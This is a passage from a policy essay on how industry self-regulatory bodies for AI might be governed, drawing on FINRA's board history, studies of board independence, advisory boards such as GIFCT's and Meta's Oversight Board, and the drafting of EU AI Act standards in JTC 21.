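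The new majority was weaker than it sounds. A temporary by-law from April 1996 required most governors to be "non-industry" but made an exception while one of those seats was vacant (SEC, 1996). A July plan set the board at 9 to 13 governors and again required a non-industry majority, but only two of those non-industry governors had to be "public" governors (SEC, 1996). The other non-industry governors could represent companies that issue shares, and those companies often depend on brokers to sell them. Twenty years later, Berkson (2016) raised this problem in *Comment Letter* about the council that hears FINRA's disciplinary appeals, and asked FINRA to add a public member to the required minimum instead of more non-industry ones.

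The last audit under the settlement also found that NASD was counting people who sat on the boards of brokerage firms as public members, although the SEC had said in 1997 that they belonged to the industry. NASD replied that its by-laws, which the SEC had approved, classed them as outsiders. Within a few years, the argument had shifted from the number of public seats to who qualified for them.

### How FINRA fills its seats

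NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. The table shows how the board's balance has changed since then and what FINRA now wants. The 2007 figures and the plan for 2010 come from SEC (2007), the 2017 figures from Stoltmann and Edwards in *FINRA Governance Review*, and the 2024 figures from FINRA.

| Board | Public | Industry | Executives | Public share |
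|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 48% |
| Planned from 2010 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 2017 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 54% |
| 2024 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 52% |
| 2026 request, smallest board | 5 | 7 | 1 | 38% |
| 2026 request, largest board | 9 | 10 | 1 | 45% |

Public governors have always outnumbered industry governors on FINRA's board, but at first they lacked a majority because the heads of the two merging regulators also had seats. The current rules allow 22 to 25 members, according to FINRA's April 2026 *Election Notice*. On a board of 22, public governors would hold exactly half the seats and again lack a majority.

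Brokerage firms elect seven of FINRA's ten industry governors. Small firms choose three, large firms three and mid-sized firms one, so the biggest brokers cannot fill every industry seat. FINRA is therefore better protected against domination by a few companies than many AI bodies that sell seats by fee tier.

FINRA explains that its board appoints the public governors from a list drawn up by its nominating committee. Public governors must make up at least half of the governors on that committee. Stoltmann and Edwards point out that if the two sides are equal, a single public governor who leans towards the industry can increase the industry's influence over who fills the public seats.

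NASD's board chose five of the first 11 public governors, the parent company of the New York Stock Exchange chose five, and the two boards chose the last one together, so these governors did not come from an independent source either. In 2007, Massachusetts' securities regulator objected to the industry picking the investors' representatives, even indirectly. It wanted groups such as the Consumer Federation of America and AARP, which represents older Americans, to help choose them.

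### FINRA's request for an industry majority

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse the balance between public and industry governors on its board. Under the proposed rules, industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two on a board of 13 to 20, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The chief executive would keep a separate seat. Industry governors would therefore have a majority on a board of 13, with seven seats, but would need one more vote on a board of 20, where they would hold ten.

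The industry could also hold the majority on the committees that handle nominations, finance, regulatory policy and executive decisions. The nominations committee matters most because an industry majority there could decide which candidates for the public seats reach the board. The audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six.

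FINRA argues that a smaller board would work more efficiently, represent a wider range of firms and make better use of the industry's expertise. It says the reasons for the 1996 safeguards have weakened, mainly because NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006 and so no longer owned a market it also policed. Professional staff now decide whether to bring enforcement cases, and members take no part in judging them.

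These are reasonable points about individual cases. A broker on the board today has much less chance to protect a friend from a fine than a market maker had in 1990. The sale of Nasdaq removed one conflict of interest, but the board also makes policy, and brokers still profit when the rules are lax.

The SEC published the request on 10 November. As of late November, the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* listed a 4 December deadline for public comments and no decision. FINRA has separately applied for release from the 1996 undertaking on its board and committees.

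Investors' lawyers want the opposite. The *FINRA One Pager* (April 2026) from PIABA, the lawyers' association, asks Congress to require a smaller board with a public majority and publicly appointed members. FINRA's board already has a narrow public majority, but PIABA accused FINRA of "securities industry appeasement" in testimony to the House of Representatives, according to PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*. PIABA's members represent investors in disputes with brokers, so they have a stake in stricter rules. But if they are even partly right, a narrow public majority has not made FINRA tough. Anyone who wants a FINRA for AI should also specify whether they mean FINRA with its current public majority or with the board it has asked for.

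### What studies of boards have found

There is little research on whether public members change what self-regulators do. State medical boards, which license and discipline American doctors, are a useful comparison because doctors usually hold most of the seats and members of the public hold some. Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, compared these boards from 1993 to 2003. Boards disciplined doctors more often if they were larger, had more staff or were organisationally independent of the state government. Public oversight made no detectable difference. Disciplining doctors more often isn't always better, but this result suggests that an AI body short of testers would gain more from hiring some than from changing who sits on its board.

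Researchers have studied company boards far more than the boards of AI safety bodies. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) covers more than 900 large American companies. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but companies with more independent boards did not go on to perform better.

Other studies find that outsiders do matter at particular moments. Weisbach (1988), in *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover*, found that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs over poor results if outsiders dominated the board. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The Value of Independent Directors*, studied how share prices moved when an independent director died suddenly, since such deaths are unrelated to the company's performance. Prices fell by 0.85% on average, so investors evidently valued these directors.

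The most relevant result for AI comes from *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014), which found that chief executives earned more and were less likely to lose their jobs over bad results at companies where a larger share of the directors had been appointed after the chief executive took over. The share of directors who were independent and had joined the board before the chief executive took over predicted good monitoring better than the usual count of independent directors did.

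Only some of this carries over to a safety body. Bhagat and Black measured financial performance, and a safety board may have to reduce its members' profits, so their result is weak evidence about whether independent directors would block a dangerous model. Weisbach's question, whether a board will act against somebody powerful, is more relevant. But shareholders can see that profits have collapsed, whereas a safety board may have to act on a disputed test result before any harm has occurred. The finding about appointments probably carries over best, because it depends on ordinary gratitude and loyalty, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI experts to feel these less than other directors do.

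### Composition drift

A board can keep the same number of public seats and still move closer to the industry. Nguyen and colleagues, writing about a FINRA for AI, call this "composition drift". They worry that changes in public members' conflicts of interest will gradually turn the board's attention away from the public's priorities.

An outside director may grow closer to AI companies through new ties, such as a seat on another board or a spouse's job, but this can also happen without them. After several years of reading company papers and dining with company directors, an outsider may come to see the companies' problems as the real ones and the public's fears as uninformed. Some of that is learning, and an outsider who never changed their mind about AI would be a poor director. However, it is difficult to tell from outside whether a director has learned something or merely become friendly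 with the companies.

In a report published by PIABA, Stoltmann and Edwards describe FINRA's chairman in 2017, who was the chief investment officer of the insurer Travelers. He had first joined NASD's board as an industry governor. NASD reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as "public" in 2006, although he worked for Travelers throughout. By 2017 he had served for about 14 years, despite a limit of two consecutive three-year terms. He also sat on the board of a bank that owned a brokerage firm.

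The report found that many other public governors had also spent long careers in finance, and that the board seldom included people known mainly as advocates for investors. FINRA's definition of "public" was therefore loose, but evidence about the governors' careers doesn't establish whether consumer advocates would have voted differently.

The report points out that FINRA's by-laws do not define the "material business relationship" that disqualifies a public governor. An AI body would face harder cases. A professor might run experiments on computing power that a developer provides for free. The head of a testing charity might hope for contracts from the companies whose models the board is judging. Another director might own an index fund with a sizeable holding in the largest developers. Banning all three would leave few candidates who understand frontier models. A charter could at least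 set financial limits, such as the proportion of a laboratory's budget that may come from developers, and specify how long before taking office a director must sell shares.

### Rules to keep directors independent

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a company and the body that checks it. The New York Stock Exchange does not count a listed company's former employees as independent directors until three years after they leave. Congress set stricter rules in 2002 for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which it created after the Enron scandal to inspect auditors. Only two of the board's five members may be accountants, and an accountant who chairs it must have been out of practice for at least five years.

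A five-year wait before joining the board is long in AI, since an engineer who left a frontier developer in 2021 would never have worked there on anything like today's models. A shorter wait, combined with a temporary ban on working for a developer after leaving the board, would fit the problem better because the ban targets members' hope of a future job. The body would probably have to pay former members during the ban.

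The hope of a future job does not necessarily make regulators lenient. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misstated accounts. Overall, the evidence suggested that lawyers fight harder to show future employers their skill, although there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. This may not apply to directors of AI safety bodies, because it is hard to see how a director would impress a developer by blocking its model, whereas a trial lawyer can impress a future employer by winning.

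Rules for directors also don't cover staff. Employees of the accounting board leaked confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the firms it inspected, and some of them wanted or had already taken jobs there. KPMG later paid the SEC $50 million over this and other misconduct.

Outside nomination addresses the weakness found in the research on co-opted boards. The SEC appoints the accounting board's members, so auditors do not choose their own inspectors. For AI, a government could appoint some directors and universities or consumer groups could appoint others, so that neither the companies nor a single president could fill the board with friends. Using several nominators would be slower, though, and each group might expect the director it chose to follow its instructions.

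Term limits force a board to replace members who may have become less independent. FINRA's proposed nine-year limit would give public governors more time to learn the business, but also more time to grow close to it. A single long term may be better than several short ones, since a director who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please whoever makes the appointments. The effect of such rules also depends on who enforces them. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (June 2026), a governor's term ends if they no longer fit the category of their seat and staying would upset the required balance, but only after a majority of the other governors decides that both conditions are met.

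Disclosure lets outsiders see a conflict, and recusal keeps a conflicted director out of a particular vote. On the hypothetical board of eleven, if the director from the company that built the model steps aside, six independents and four company directors remain, so the independents could still win with one of them absent. But the other four company directors work for the developer's competitors, and may want to hurt it or to avoid setting a precedent. If they step aside too, only the six independents remain, which is too few to vote if the board requires a quorum of seven.

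In 2026, the SEC adopted *Commission Quorum Requirement*, a rule that lets a single commissioner decide a matter if all the others are disqualified. This keeps the agency working, but it gives one person the power of the whole commission.

Recusal does little for general rules. A testing standard affects every developer, so either all the company directors step aside or none do. Recusal also requires someone to check that directors leave the room. Stoltmann and Edwards cite a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The SEC told the GAO that it reviewed the make-up of FINRA's board but had not examined conflicts of interest or recusals.

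### What this means for the four designs

Supporters of member-run bodies can point to the finding that staff numbers matter, and to how weak the evidence is that outsiders improve results. The NASD scandal counts most against member-run bodies that are meant to punish their members. It counts much less against forums that only exchange warnings, because they have no disciplinary process for members to weaken.

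The case for a self-regulator with independent directors still holds, but "an independent majority" is too vague. Supporters should ask for at least one more independent director than a majority requires, a strict definition of independence, and nominations from outside the industry. They should also ask for the balance of seats to be fixed in law, because FINRA can change its own with only the SEC's consent. In Law and Hansen's study, medical boards that were separate from the state government disciplined more doctors, which gives the case some support.

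If civil society groups and academics choose their own directors, as they do at the Global Network Initiative, the companies cannot handpick their critics. This is the strongest argument for dividing board seats among constituencies. However, small charities find it hardest to send someone to every meeting, and the board in the hypothetical example lost its majority when one director was ill.

Public bodies have the clearest rules on outside jobs. The SEC bars its commissioners and staff from working for any business it regulates, including as a director, so some of FINRA's public governors would have had to give up their other positions to serve at the SEC. But a president chooses the commissioners and may well choose people from the industry. Government control also may not make oversight stricter, since the medical boards closer to the state government disciplined fewer doctors.

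## Can an advisory board change what the governing board decides?

Companies that will not give outsiders a seat on the governing board often offer them a place on an advisory board instead. Defenders say advisers can influence decisions without a vote, because they may know things the directors don't and because a board that ignores well-known experts risks having them resign and explain why. Critics reply that the companies benefit from the experts' reputations while keeping every decision for themselves. If an adviser has promised confidentiality, outsiders can't tell whether they agreed with a decision or argued against it and lost.

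The useful cases for judging an advisory board's influence are those in which the advisers wanted something the governing board did not, because directors readily accept suggestions that require them to give nothing up. Such cases are hard to find. A company that drops a bad plan on its advisers' recommendation has little reason to disclose the plan, and companies may well credit their advisers for good decisions they would have made anyway.

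### The Frontier Model Forum's promised advisory board

In July 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months". They repeated the promise that October, when they named Meserole as the Forum's first director (Reuters, 2023). In September 2024 the Forum still described the board in the future tense on its website, as a "global advisory board" of leaders from across the AI world, including academics and civil society, that would inform its work.

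The Frontier Model Forum's annual report of December 2025 names no advisers, and by September 2026 the Forum had removed the sentence about an advisory board from its website. None of these documents shows whether the board ever met or whether the Forum formally gave up the plan. The Forum may have recruited advisers without naming them, though that would be odd, since naming them could have reassured outsiders.

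The Frontier Model Forum does consult people outside its member companies. Its annual report describes regular meetings with internal and external biosafety experts about threats, tests and safeguards. But those experts advise on managing one kind of risk, not on the Forum's overall strategy. Apparently nobody outside the Forum could make it keep the promise.

### Advice at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

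The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has left a much fuller record. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to keep terrorist material off their services. Its members share "hashes", digital fingerprints of known terrorist content, so that one platform can recognise a video that another has already found. By the end of 2025 it had 39 members, including Anthropic, and about 2.4 million hashes, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). GIFCT has the structure that the Frontier Model Forum promised, although it is not an AI safety body. The founding companies control the operating board, and an Independent Advisory Committee of governments and civil society advises them.

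Before the committee began work, fifteen human rights groups, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, refused to apply for places on it. In a joint letter on the website of APC, a network of digital rights groups that also signed, they predicted that civil society's part would be "window-dressing". They feared that small platforms would use the database to delete posts automatically, including lawful speech and evidence of war crimes. They also expected governments on the committee to press companies to remove content without going to court, and pointed out that some charities depend on those governments for money. They demanded an independent human rights assessment and an outside audit of the content behind the hashes.

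GIFCT did commission an assessment from the consultancy BSR, which worked on it from December 2020 to May 2021. In *A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*, BSR (2021) disclosed that GIFCT had paid for the work but that BSR had kept editorial control. BSR concluded that a board of four founding companies was "not a sustainable model" and that GIFCT should consider sharing decisions with other groups in two years' time. The groups that stayed away therefore got at least one thing they had asked for, though GIFCT may have been planning an assessment anyway.

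The groups that joined had few rights at first. GIFCT's (2021) interim terms for the committee gave its chair a non-voting seat on the operating board and required the committee to report every year, but the board did not have to respond.

By September 2023 the committee was frustrated. In GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), it complained that the board had chosen a new executive director without consulting it, "despite repeated requests". GIFCT quickly acknowledged the committee's advice, but members often could not tell what the board had done with it. Civil society members, who had less time to spare than governments, were losing interest as a result. The committee also admitted that it had delivered some advice late and had removed members who did not turn up.

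The table follows the main requests to their outcomes.

| What the advisers wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| More member companies, especially small and high-risk platforms | Membership grew from 24 in mid-2023 to 39 at the end of 2025, but the committee found in its 2024 report that many members were subsidiaries and that new ones were not high-risk |
| Working groups that produce practical tools | GIFCT streamlined the groups, and more technology companies took part |
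| A smaller platform on the operating board by mid-2024 | The board revised its bylaws in 2024, and members elected Discord and Twitch in December 2025 |
| Consultation on the choice of executive director | The board made its choice without the committee |
| Written replies saying what the board had accepted or rejected, and why | The committee's terms now require a formal response |
| Consideration of a board shared with other groups (BSR's proposal) | Every director still comes from a company |

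The founders readily took advice that made GIFCT larger or more useful, but they wanted a larger GIFCT too, so it is hard to credit the committee with much of this. They moved more slowly on advice that would have weakened their control. In GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025), the committee praised progress on many of its 31 recommendations and said that the new bylaws would allow five to seven directors, with at least one from a small platform. GIFCT (2025) announced the board's first two elected members, Discord and Twitch, about eighteen months after the committee's deadline. Neither is clearly a small platform, since Discord is one of the biggest chat services and Twitch belongs to Amazon. The founders keep three of the five seats, so they can still outvote the new members.

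The committee gave its most awkward advice in 2023, when it warned that some platforms had cut the teams that remove extremist content and that some members were not meeting their basic commitments. It named no company, but asked GIFCT to hold the companies on its board to the same standards as everyone else. Some GIFCT members thought that having X, formerly Twitter, on the board was damaging its credibility, according to a Sunday Times story summarised by The Jerusalem Post. X left in 2025. GIFCT said that X wanted to focus on its own safety work and thanked it for its contributions, but did not mention any action against it.

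The committee most clearly succeeded in improving its own position. Under the current terms (GIFCT, 2026), the operating board must respond formally to the committee's recommendations and send it summarised minutes. GIFCT's staff must share relevant board papers before the committee meets, and the budget must cover a secretariat. The committee had asked for written replies in 2023, and by March 2025 it said the board could ignore its advice only if it gave reasons.

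A board that promises to respond to advice keeps more of its power than one that promises to follow it. These changes have not satisfied the committee. In GIFCT's latest annual report, the committee's chair relays a unanimous call for "more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with the board. The committee has also had trouble filling its places. Its terms call for at least 12 non-governmental members, but GIFCT's *Governance* page lists ten besides the chair.

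### Three boards that came to a sudden end

Google and the police equipment maker Axon each set up a board to advise a single company. Their experience applies only partly to an industry body, because one chief executive can quickly change a company's decision, while advisers to an association have to persuade several competitors.

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council on AI that was to meet four times that year. More than two thousand employees signed a petition to remove council member Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to the inclusion of the head of a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

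Google abolished the council before it gave any advice, so the case shows how quickly a company can remove its advisers, but not whether Google would have listened to them. The employees helped to change Google's mind in nine days, although they had no formal advisory role.

Axon's board lasted longer, and in 2019 Axon took its advice not to put facial recognition on police body cameras. The board had argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough, so Axon may have given up a product that would have caused it trouble anyway.

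In the spring of 2022, a majority of Axon's AI ethics board advised against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, the company's electric stun weapons. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. It had not consulted the board about the plan. Within four days, Axon's chief executive had paused the project and nine of the board's eleven members had announced their resignations.

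This case supports both sides of the argument. Axon first ignored its advisers, then backed down when most of them publicly resigned. But the public was also alarmed, so the resignations may not have been decisive. Advisers can also make this threat only once, and the nine who had left were in no position to check whether the pause lasted.

The US Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board advised a government instead of a company. The department announced it in April 2024 with 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as civil rights leaders and academics. That November the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on who should do what to keep AI safe in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. Two months later the new administration dismissed the board's members along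 with the department's other advisers. The board had existed for less than nine months, too short a time to tell whether its advice changed much.

The dismissals also interrupted work in progress. The department's Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating attacks by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, when a memo of 20 January 2025 ended its members' appointments, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. Dismissing an advisory board's members could similarly interrupt an investigation of an accident with an AI model.

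### Binding rulings at Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, has both binding and advisory powers. Users of Facebook and Instagram can ask it to review Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up. Meta has to carry out the ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta may reject these recommendations but has to respond publicly.

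In a 2023 case, Meta had left up a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta took down the video, as it had to, but refused to suspend the accounts.

The board's legal form gives it some protection. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that runs the board and contracts with its members. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and have a large part in choosing their successors. Meta therefore cannot easily punish the board for one unwelcome ruling, although it could decline to renew its funding when the current commitment ends.

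However, the Oversight Board can make binding decisions only on whether Meta applied its rules properly to a post, and Meta sets those rules. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board criticised Meta that April for announcing the changes hastily, but it could not reverse them.

An AI safety body could copy Meta's arrangement by letting an outside panel make binding rulings on individual models while the governing board kept control of the testing standard. Meta's record is weak evidence that developers would accept such a panel, because taking down a video has almost no effect on Meta's business, while a developer that held back its best model for six months could lose its lead to a competitor.

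How well a ruling can be enforced also depends on its legal basis. If a company has only signed a contract to obey, a court may well order it to pay compensation rather than comply. Rights in company law are stronger. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and is designed to let it eventually elect a majority. An industry association's charter could require the advisory board's consent for certain decisions, such as weakening a test. The charter would also have to require the advisory board's consent for changes to that clause, or the governing board could delete it.

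### What makes advice hard to ignore

Most advisory boards will never get powers like these and have to rely on persuasion, so the choice of members is especially important. Directors are more likely to listen to senior people with technical, legal or ethical expertise, but such people tend to have the least time, and a board made up only of famous people may not read the papers for its meetings.

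Even good advisers need the right documents. In 2021 the Oversight Board complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about a system that gave posts by prominent users special treatment. The Oversight Board learned much more after journalists published leaked documents. GIFCT's committee also complained that it sometimes had too little time to review what GIFCT's board sent. These cases show that advisers do worse without information, though they don't prove that information alone will get advice accepted. In an AI safety body, advisers would need the full results of a model's tests, because the developer could leave the worst result out of a summary or make it hard to find in a very long report.

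The case for giving advisers their own staff rests more on argument. Axon paid each of its advisers $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the Policing Project, a centre at New York University, did research and drafted reports for them. With this support the board won on facial recognition but lost on drones, so staff were evidently not enough. Still, part-time advisers can hardly check a developer's safety tests by themselves. It also matters who employs the staff. GIFCT employs the committee's secretariat and manages it jointly with the chair, who is a paid GIFCT contractor, so neither the staff nor the chair can criticise GIFCT without criticising the organisation that pays them.

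The evidence for giving advisory boards a right to publish is somewhat better. Outsiders know about the dispute over GIFCT's executive director only because the committee described it in a report that GIFCT posted on its website. Several of the changes the committee wanted came after that report, although private pressure may have contributed as much. The committee's terms give it no express right to publish if GIFCT objects, so publication partly depends on GIFCT's goodwill.

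AI safety advisers would sometimes have good reason to withhold information, such as a method of getting a model to help with a biological weapon. Their charter could let them publish everything else, with someone other than the developer deciding what to remove.

A duty to reply lets outsiders count refusals. Meta had to answer the recommendation on Hun Sen, so its refusal is public. The committee at GIFCT fought for such a duty, which suggests that people who do advisory work find it valuable. But neither case shows a governing board changing its mind because it had to write down its reasons. A vague reply would satisfy most versions of the duty, so the charter should require a separate answer to each recommendation by a fixed date.

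The evidence is strongest for protecting advisory boards from dismissal, though it comes mostly from boards that lacked this protection. Google and the Department of Homeland Security could both abolish their boards at will, and both did so. The Oversight Board has much better protection and has ruled against Meta many times. GIFCT's committee has a level of protection between these. Expelling a member requires a two-thirds vote of the committee, but the operating board endorses new members and can ask the vice-chair to replace a chair who breaks the committee's rules. A legislature can also establish an advisory body in law, as the EU did with its scientific panel, so that officials cannot abolish it at will.

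Advisers have the most bargaining power before they accept, while the company still wants their names for the announcement, so that is the best time to ask for access, staff, publication, replies and fixed terms, and to have them written into the charter. After joining, advisers can still threaten to resign, but if they follow through they lose their place on the board, as Axon's advisers found.

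## Who writes the rules in the working groups?

Working groups write the text that advisory boards comment on. By the time a draft reaches the governing board, the working group has usually made most of the important choices, and the directors can do little except accept or reject the draft.

Before a working group can write a standard for checking whether hiring software discriminates against women, somebody has to set its scope. If the scope covers programs that rank applicants but not programs that decide who sees a job advert, nobody can add adverts later without reopening the project. The governing board or a public agency formally sets the scope, but it often approves one suggested by people who later join the group.

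An editor then writes the first draft or adapts one from a member. The draft might require the software to select women at at least 90% of the rate for men, or only require the company to have a procedure for looking into differences. Anyone who wants something else has to argue for a change and supply better wording.

The group then receives comments, perhaps hundreds of them. The editor proposes an answer to each, and the convenor (many standards bodies' name for a working group's chair) judges whether the group has reached consensus. Consensus usually means that nobody maintains a serious objection, so the convenor has some freedom to decide which objections are serious. The convenor and the body's managers also control the timetable. Short deadlines favour people whose employers let them work on the standard full-time. Companies that would prefer no standard benefit from long delays.

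The board votes last. A director who thinks 90% is too low can vote against the whole document, but then there may be no standard for another year. Few directors could work out a better figure themselves, so boards rarely rewrite technical work. At the AI Alliance, the boards generally stay out of working groups' decisions. In NIST's consortium, the agency decides what to publish, and the Frontier Model Forum's workstreams don't include outsiders.

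### The European committee on AI standards

In 2021 two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which is writing the standards for the EU's AI Act. The Act requires sellers of high-risk AI systems, such as software used in schools, workplaces and courts, to manage risks and use suitable data, but it leaves most of the detail to these standards. If the European Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that companies following it comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so most companies will treat the standard as if it were law.

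The European Commission set the scope of the standards in May 2023, when it asked for standards on ten topics, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the Act and warn about drafts that the Commission would reject, but the Commission told the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026 that they do not vote or help draft the standards.

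Experts enter JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. They typically pay a membership fee and join a national "mirror committee", which agrees the country's position. National delegations vote on strategy and the drafts. In the working groups that write the text, however, experts speak for themselves and their employers. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have a legal right to take part but cannot vote.

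This system favours companies with offices in many countries, because they can join several national committees. In its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes an expert who had seen people from seven countries voice very similar opinions: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position agreed by the national committee, but can do so with more or less enthusiasm.

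Few members do the writing. National committees may have more than a hundred members on paper, but an officer on one committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

A dispute over quality management shows how much the starting text matters. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, and was also the editor of JTC 21's work on the subject. According to an expert on both committees, large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt the international text. But that text treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the international definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

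JTC 21 eventually agreed to review the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing what did not. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission later ruled the international standard unsuitable for this part of the Act, so the critics' main point is well supported, even though Corporate Europe Observatory relied heavily on anonymous sources. The companies did not get their whole text adopted, but their opponents had to argue for a year over wording they had not chosen, and might well have lost if the Commission had lacked the power to refuse the result.

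### How many of the drafters work for companies

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added a few from other people's posts and from conference profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks, and 13 for civil society. The remaining 29 fell outside those groups.

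It also counted the members of three national committees that publish their names.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16% | 9% |
| France | No total given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | No figure given | No figure given |

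The national figures are more reliable than the JTC 21 sample because they come from published lists. The JTC 21 sample is large but incomplete. The Commission said at the time that more than 200 experts were involved, and CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* put the number at more than 300 in May 2025, with over 1,000 more in national committees. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online, but consultants may be, since they use LinkedIn to find clients and have a reason to advertise their part in writing the rules.

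The Commission has given two different answers. In January 2025 it accepted that industry still held the majority, and called this a natural feature of highly technical work. A year later it cited a questionnaire, sent out by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many people had answered.

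Both counts could be roughly right, because much depends on whether a consultant counts as independent. If all 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample had described themselves as independent, up to 62% of the same 143 people would have counted as coming from outside industry. But an AI company may pay a consultant it does not employ to attend, and JTC 21's members do not have to disclose their clients publicly.

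Neither count measures who writes the rules. A company with four employees in the committee, as Microsoft and IBM each had in early 2025, can assign one to every difficult clause, while a charity's only expert may have to miss some meetings. But a representative of Small Business Standards, which speaks for small firms, chairs the working group on risk management and quality management, and would count as only one member among hundreds.

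### The decision to speed up

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. In slides published by the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC attributed the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who were new to drafting. Inclusion therefore contributed to the delay. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suspected that large technology companies were also stalling to keep the work at international level, where the companies have more influence, but the sources offered no direct proof.

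On 30 September 2025 the organisations' Technical Board, which oversees all their standards, postponed any new project that the Commission had not asked for, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. Two weeks later the board made a bigger change by asking JTC 21 to have a small number of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts "for information and final comments", a much weaker role than writing them.

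The board also removed the second vote on a draft. Normally the national bodies vote after a public enquiry, the working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies vote again on the final text. Under the new rule, CEN and CENELEC can publish a draft straight after a successful enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version instead. So even if a charity found a real gap in a test for bias and persuaded everyone that it was right, companies could still rely on the faulty test until the revision came out.

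The leaders of several standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC to ask them to reinstate the consensus-driven process. They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They had an interest in the outcome because they were losing control of their drafts, but they also knew the texts better than anyone on the Technical Board. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) notes that the affected drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Companies and civil society are most likely to disagree on these subjects.

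CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that anyone could still comment during the enquiry. JTC 21's chair drew up a plan meant to take the experts' concerns into account. The case for exceptional measures has some force, because a standard that arrives after the law takes effect leaves companies unsure how to comply and protects nobody in the meantime. But choosing people who are "already active" favours those whose employers can pay for them to spend a lot of time on standards work. Two colleagues from one company also have far more influence in a group of six or eight than they would among 300.

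The quality management standard moved ahead of the others. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. In *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC expected the risk management standard to follow soon. In February 2026 the Commission had not yet approved any standard for the Act, and CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of the year.

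The case for hurrying is weaker now that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). With more than a year before the first of these dates, JTC 21 could answer the comments before publication, and there seems to be no good reason to skip the second vote.

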